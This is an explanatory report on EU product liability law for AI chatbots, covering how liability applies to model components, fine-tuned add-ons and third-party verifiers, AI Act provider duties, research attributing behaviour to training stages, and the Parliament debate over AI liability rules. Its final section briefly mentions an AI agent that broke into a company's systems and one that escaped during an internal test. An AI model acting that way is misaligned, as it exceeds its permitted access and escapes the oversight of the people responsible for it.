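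Germany has since joined the first group, so at least four of the 27 countries have passed their laws. The German parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed that month and applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late (Swedish parliament 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

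Countries may make the rules stricter or looser only where the directive allows it. Even so, Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. A Brussels business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

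### A separate maker, not a separate function

Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is integrated into a product or interconnected with it. Raw materials count, and so do digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. This legal sense is much wider than the engineering one, because the item doesn't have to be a block in a designer's diagram or have a function that anyone can describe.

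Under Article 8, a product's manufacturer is liable for harm from any defective component that it built in or allowed others to build in. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective. Article 12 makes them jointly liable, so a user with €200,000 in damages can claim the whole sum from either company but cannot recover it twice.

The definition of a component, read literally, could cover a single attention head. But the component rule matters in practice only when somebody else made the part, because the chatbot's manufacturer is already liable for everything in it. If the manufacturer trained an expert subnetwork jointly with the rest of the model, the rule gives the user nobody else to sue, even if researchers prove that the subnetwork handled only drug interactions and computed the wrong thing.

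In a model like FlexOlmo, whose experts can have separate owners, a hospital that supplied an expert commercially would be the maker of a component. The user could claim from the hospital if a defect in its expert made the chatbot defective. If the expert was sound but the router failed to choose it, only the company that assembled the chatbot would be liable.

Article 11(1)(f) also protects the maker of a defective component if the fault in the product is due to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions to the component's maker. Suppose the chatbot company had asked the hospital for an expert trained only on adult patients' records, and the chatbot then gave bad advice about a child. The hospital could use this defence, but it would have to prove that the company's instructions caused the fault. If volunteers had released the expert as free, open-source software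 outside any commercial activity, the directive would not apply to them, but the company that built it into a commercial chatbot would still be liable.

A fine-tuned add-on, meaning a small set of extra weights that adapts a finished model, can fall under either of two rules. If the chatbot company installs the add-on or consents to it, the add-on is a component. If another firm adds it without that consent and sells the result, Article 8(2) treats that firm as a manufacturer of the whole product, provided the change is substantial. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it meets both of these tests:

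- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Turning a general chatbot into a medical adviser could well qualify.

Article 11(1)(g) exempts the firm from liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence suits a car, where someone who fits a new engine can show that the brake valve is untouched. In a transformer, an add-on in layer 10 changes what every later layer receives, so few parts are clearly unaffected. The firm would do better to run the original model without the add-on. If that model also produces the claim that the two medicines are safe together, the defect predates the add-on. A court might accept this as evidence, although the test only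 compares behaviour and does not identify an unaffected part, as the defence requires.

The last case is an agent module from a second vendor, such as a verifier that the chatbot company buys to check its answers. The vendor is the maker of a component. It can cite the company's instructions as a defence if the company asked for a verifier that checks only spelling, but not if the company asked for one that checks facts and it approves a false claim. The directive has no equivalent of the rule by which researchers blame the earliest decisive error in an agents' log. If one vendor's searcher reported the false claim and another's verifier missed it, both vendors could be liable for the full amount.

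A verifier built by the chatbot company would not give the user anyone else to sue, even though its function would be clearer than that of any expert described so far. If the hospital supplied an expert, the user could also sue the hospital, whether or not anyone could say what that expert does.

### Recourse between the companies

Suppose the chatbot company pays the user the whole €200,000. Article 14 then lets it claim from any other company that was liable for the same damage, but leaves the details, including how to divide the sum, to national law. The faulty part can matter a great deal at this stage.

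| Part | Liable to the user besides the chatbot company | Likely argument over recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trained jointly with the rest | Nobody | None |
| Expert from a hospital | Hospital | Did the expert compute the wrong thing, or did the router misuse it? |
| Add-on that the company installed | Add-on's maker | Did the error come from the add-on, the original model or the combination? |
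| Verifier from a second vendor | Vendor | Did it fail at its task, or did the company give it incomplete information? |

The chatbot company may find it harder to prove its case than the user did. The presumption in Article 10(4) helps a person who claims compensation for damage from a defective product, and a company trying to recover money it has paid out may not qualify. Article 5 does allow claims by someone who has taken over the injured person's rights, so in some countries the company might try to use the presumption on that basis. Otherwise it would have to prove its case under the ordinary national rules.

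It would then need evidence that researchers are still learning to produce, such as reruns of the verifier, or of the chatbot with its router overridden. It could also compare the chatbot with and without the add-on. But if the false answer appears only when the add-on and the original weights are both present, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Companies can avoid much of this by contract. They could agree in advance that the vendor will bear 30% of any payment, whichever component was defective. Such a deal binds only the companies, since Article 15 prevents them from limiting what they owe the injured person. Under Article 12, a manufacturer also has no claim against the maker of a software component if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it released the component and the manufacturer agreed to waive recourse.

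### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, such as certain AI systems in medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, broadly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 25 determines who counts as the provider when several companies are involved. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, changed parts of Article 25, and the current text is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

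A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a firm turned a general chatbot into a medical product that counts as high-risk, the firm would replace the original developer as its provider. Under the directive, by contrast, the firm's liability does not automatically release the original manufacturer.

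Under the amended article, the original developer must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. This duty does not apply if the developer clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not.

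None of these duties requires a supplier to say what a particular head or expert does. A supplier could describe a known failure mode by saying only that the model misses interactions when users give brand names. But the documents and access could later help companies argue about recourse. That benefit will take time because, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending law also deferred dates for high-risk systems.

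Inside a single company, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility among people. Its Commitment 8 concerns systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must define and allocate:

- risk oversight
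- risk ownership
- risk support and monitoring
- risk assurance

The provider has to describe in its Safety and Security Framework how it allocates responsibility, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. This way of dividing responsibility is relevant even to one wrong answer about two medicines, which is not a systemic risk, because a manager can be responsible for a risk that no engineer can locate in the network.

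### Training stages as units

Several companies may each have trained the same model in turn, so the stages of its training are an obvious alternative to its internal parts. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model's behaviour would have differed if the updates from one stage had never happened. For a stage $S$, they define the effect as

$$\tau_S = \gamma(x,\theta) - \gamma(x,\theta^{-S})$$

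where $\theta$ is the finished model's weights, $\theta^{-S}$ is the weights it would have had without that stage, and $\gamma$ measures its behaviour on input $x$, for instance by the log probability of the word "safe". If $\tau_S$ is positive, the stage made that word more likely.

Finding $\theta^{-S}$ exactly requires retraining the model. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues estimate how far each training step moved the weights and how much of that movement remained after the later steps. They then calculate how much the remaining change affects the behaviour, and add up the results for every step in the stage.

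Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has one weight and one step raises it by 0.10. Each later step shrinks the difference to 80% of its previous size, so after three more steps about $0.10 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.051$ remains. If raising the final weight by 1 would raise the log probability of "safe" by 3, the original step's score is about 0.15, which means it made "safe" roughly 17% more likely.

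The estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining on handwritten digits, with an average correlation of 0.95. In harder tests with three stages each, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 for photographs of faces, from 0.86 to 0.98 for comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and from 0.74 to 0.98 for chest X-rays.

The method could also guide a repair. A language model had learned to associate words about race, gender and religion with toxic comments. Zhang and colleagues divided its fine-tuning into ten stages and retrained it without the three that seemed to strengthen this association most, and the association weakened. When they instead left out the two stages that seemed to weaken the association, it grew stronger.

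For large chatbots, the method is least reliable for pretraining, the first and longest stage, where it would be most useful. The limit on its error grows exponentially with the number of steps from the start of a stage to the end of training. An investigator doesn't need an estimate for the last stage if the company has kept the version from before it, because they can run that version. The method also requires a detailed training record, and Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether it can work for large models. Their formulas assume a simpler optimiser than developers normally use for language models.

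Redundancy is another familiar difficulty. If pretraining and fine-tuning both taught the chatbot that the medicines are safe together, leaving out either stage might change nothing. A stage can also have a large effect without being at fault. Pretraining may have supplied the false claim, but a later safety stage was meant to remove such claims.

Even so, training stages are easier to identify than attention heads or the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. A company knows when each stage began, who ran it and what data they used, so two expert witnesses would at least start with the same list of components.

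### The chain of design decisions

Some causes of the bad answer may have left no trace in the weights. The company might have marketed a general chatbot to patients, or removed a warning to ask a pharmacist. To take in decisions like these, Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, treats an AI system's output as the product of human intentions at five layers. These are layers of development and use, not of the network:

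| Layer | Decision | Usual decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the system should optimise | Investor or developer |
| 1 | Training data, design and alignment | Developer |
| 2 | Audience, instructions and safeguards | Company that deploys it |
| 3 | Prompts and other instructions | User |
| 4 | Watching for harm and responding to it | User or operator |

At each layer, a court would ask whether the decision belonged to the party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of responsibility the party should bear. Hilbert would assign more responsibility to parties whose intentions were more specific to the harmful output. A company that makes a die that can land only one way has chosen the result. If the die is ordinary, the company has chosen only the probabilities, but it can still be responsible for a risk it should have foreseen.

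Hilbert discusses a case much like that of the two medicines, in which a chatbot offered as a health service answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. The causes include how readily the model was made to answer rather than decline, its tendency to invent facts, and the decision to use it for health. None of these can be traced to a specific parameter. Hilbert sees this as a problem of evidence and suggests a presumption of defect that the company can rebut, which is close to what Article 10(4) now provides.

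The proposal is persuasive about where to look for answerable people, but less helpful about how much each should pay. Almost every language model has learned to predict the next token, so tracing a bad answer to that objective hardly distinguishes this chatbot from any other. The division of liability therefore depends mostly on what was foreseeable, and two courts could reasonably disagree about that. Hilbert accepts that the law divides shares by a rule rather than by precise probabilities. One possible model is the American rules on polluted sites, under which each contributor has to show why its share should be smaller.

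The user would not need any of this to claim under the directive, because no-fault liability does not depend on what the company intended. It could be more useful afterwards, when a national court divides the €200,000 between the chatbot company and its suppliers. A record of training stages might show that an add-on made the false answer more likely. The account of design decisions would prompt the court to ask who chose to offer the add-on to patients and whether they had tested it on common medicines.

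### The dispute over new AI liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The European Parliament argued about that decision on 22 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

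Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger: if one exploded at home, people would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force, and that calls for more regulation are out of touch.

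Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said repeatedly that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of the Parliament see gaps that leave people and businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm. He named the centre-right member Axel Voss among them, so the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly.

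The Product Liability Directive already treats the maker of a defective chatbot that injures someone at home much like the maker of a phone charger, so the charger comparison is a weaker argument for a new law than it sounds. The gap is clearer in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. The directive compensates only natural persons, and it excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes, so a company could not claim under it for damage an AI agent did to its systems. An agent that escaped during an internal test also might not count as a product on the market.

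As Kokalari points out, lawmakers have not yet seen the AI Act work in full. But the Act mainly sets duties and penalties, and a fine does not compensate the victim. A business in that position would have to rely on national law, where it would often need to prove that the AI company was at fault. It could try to do so by showing that the company ran the test without adequate isolation. The business would not then need to identify which agent, or which part of the model, went wrong first.
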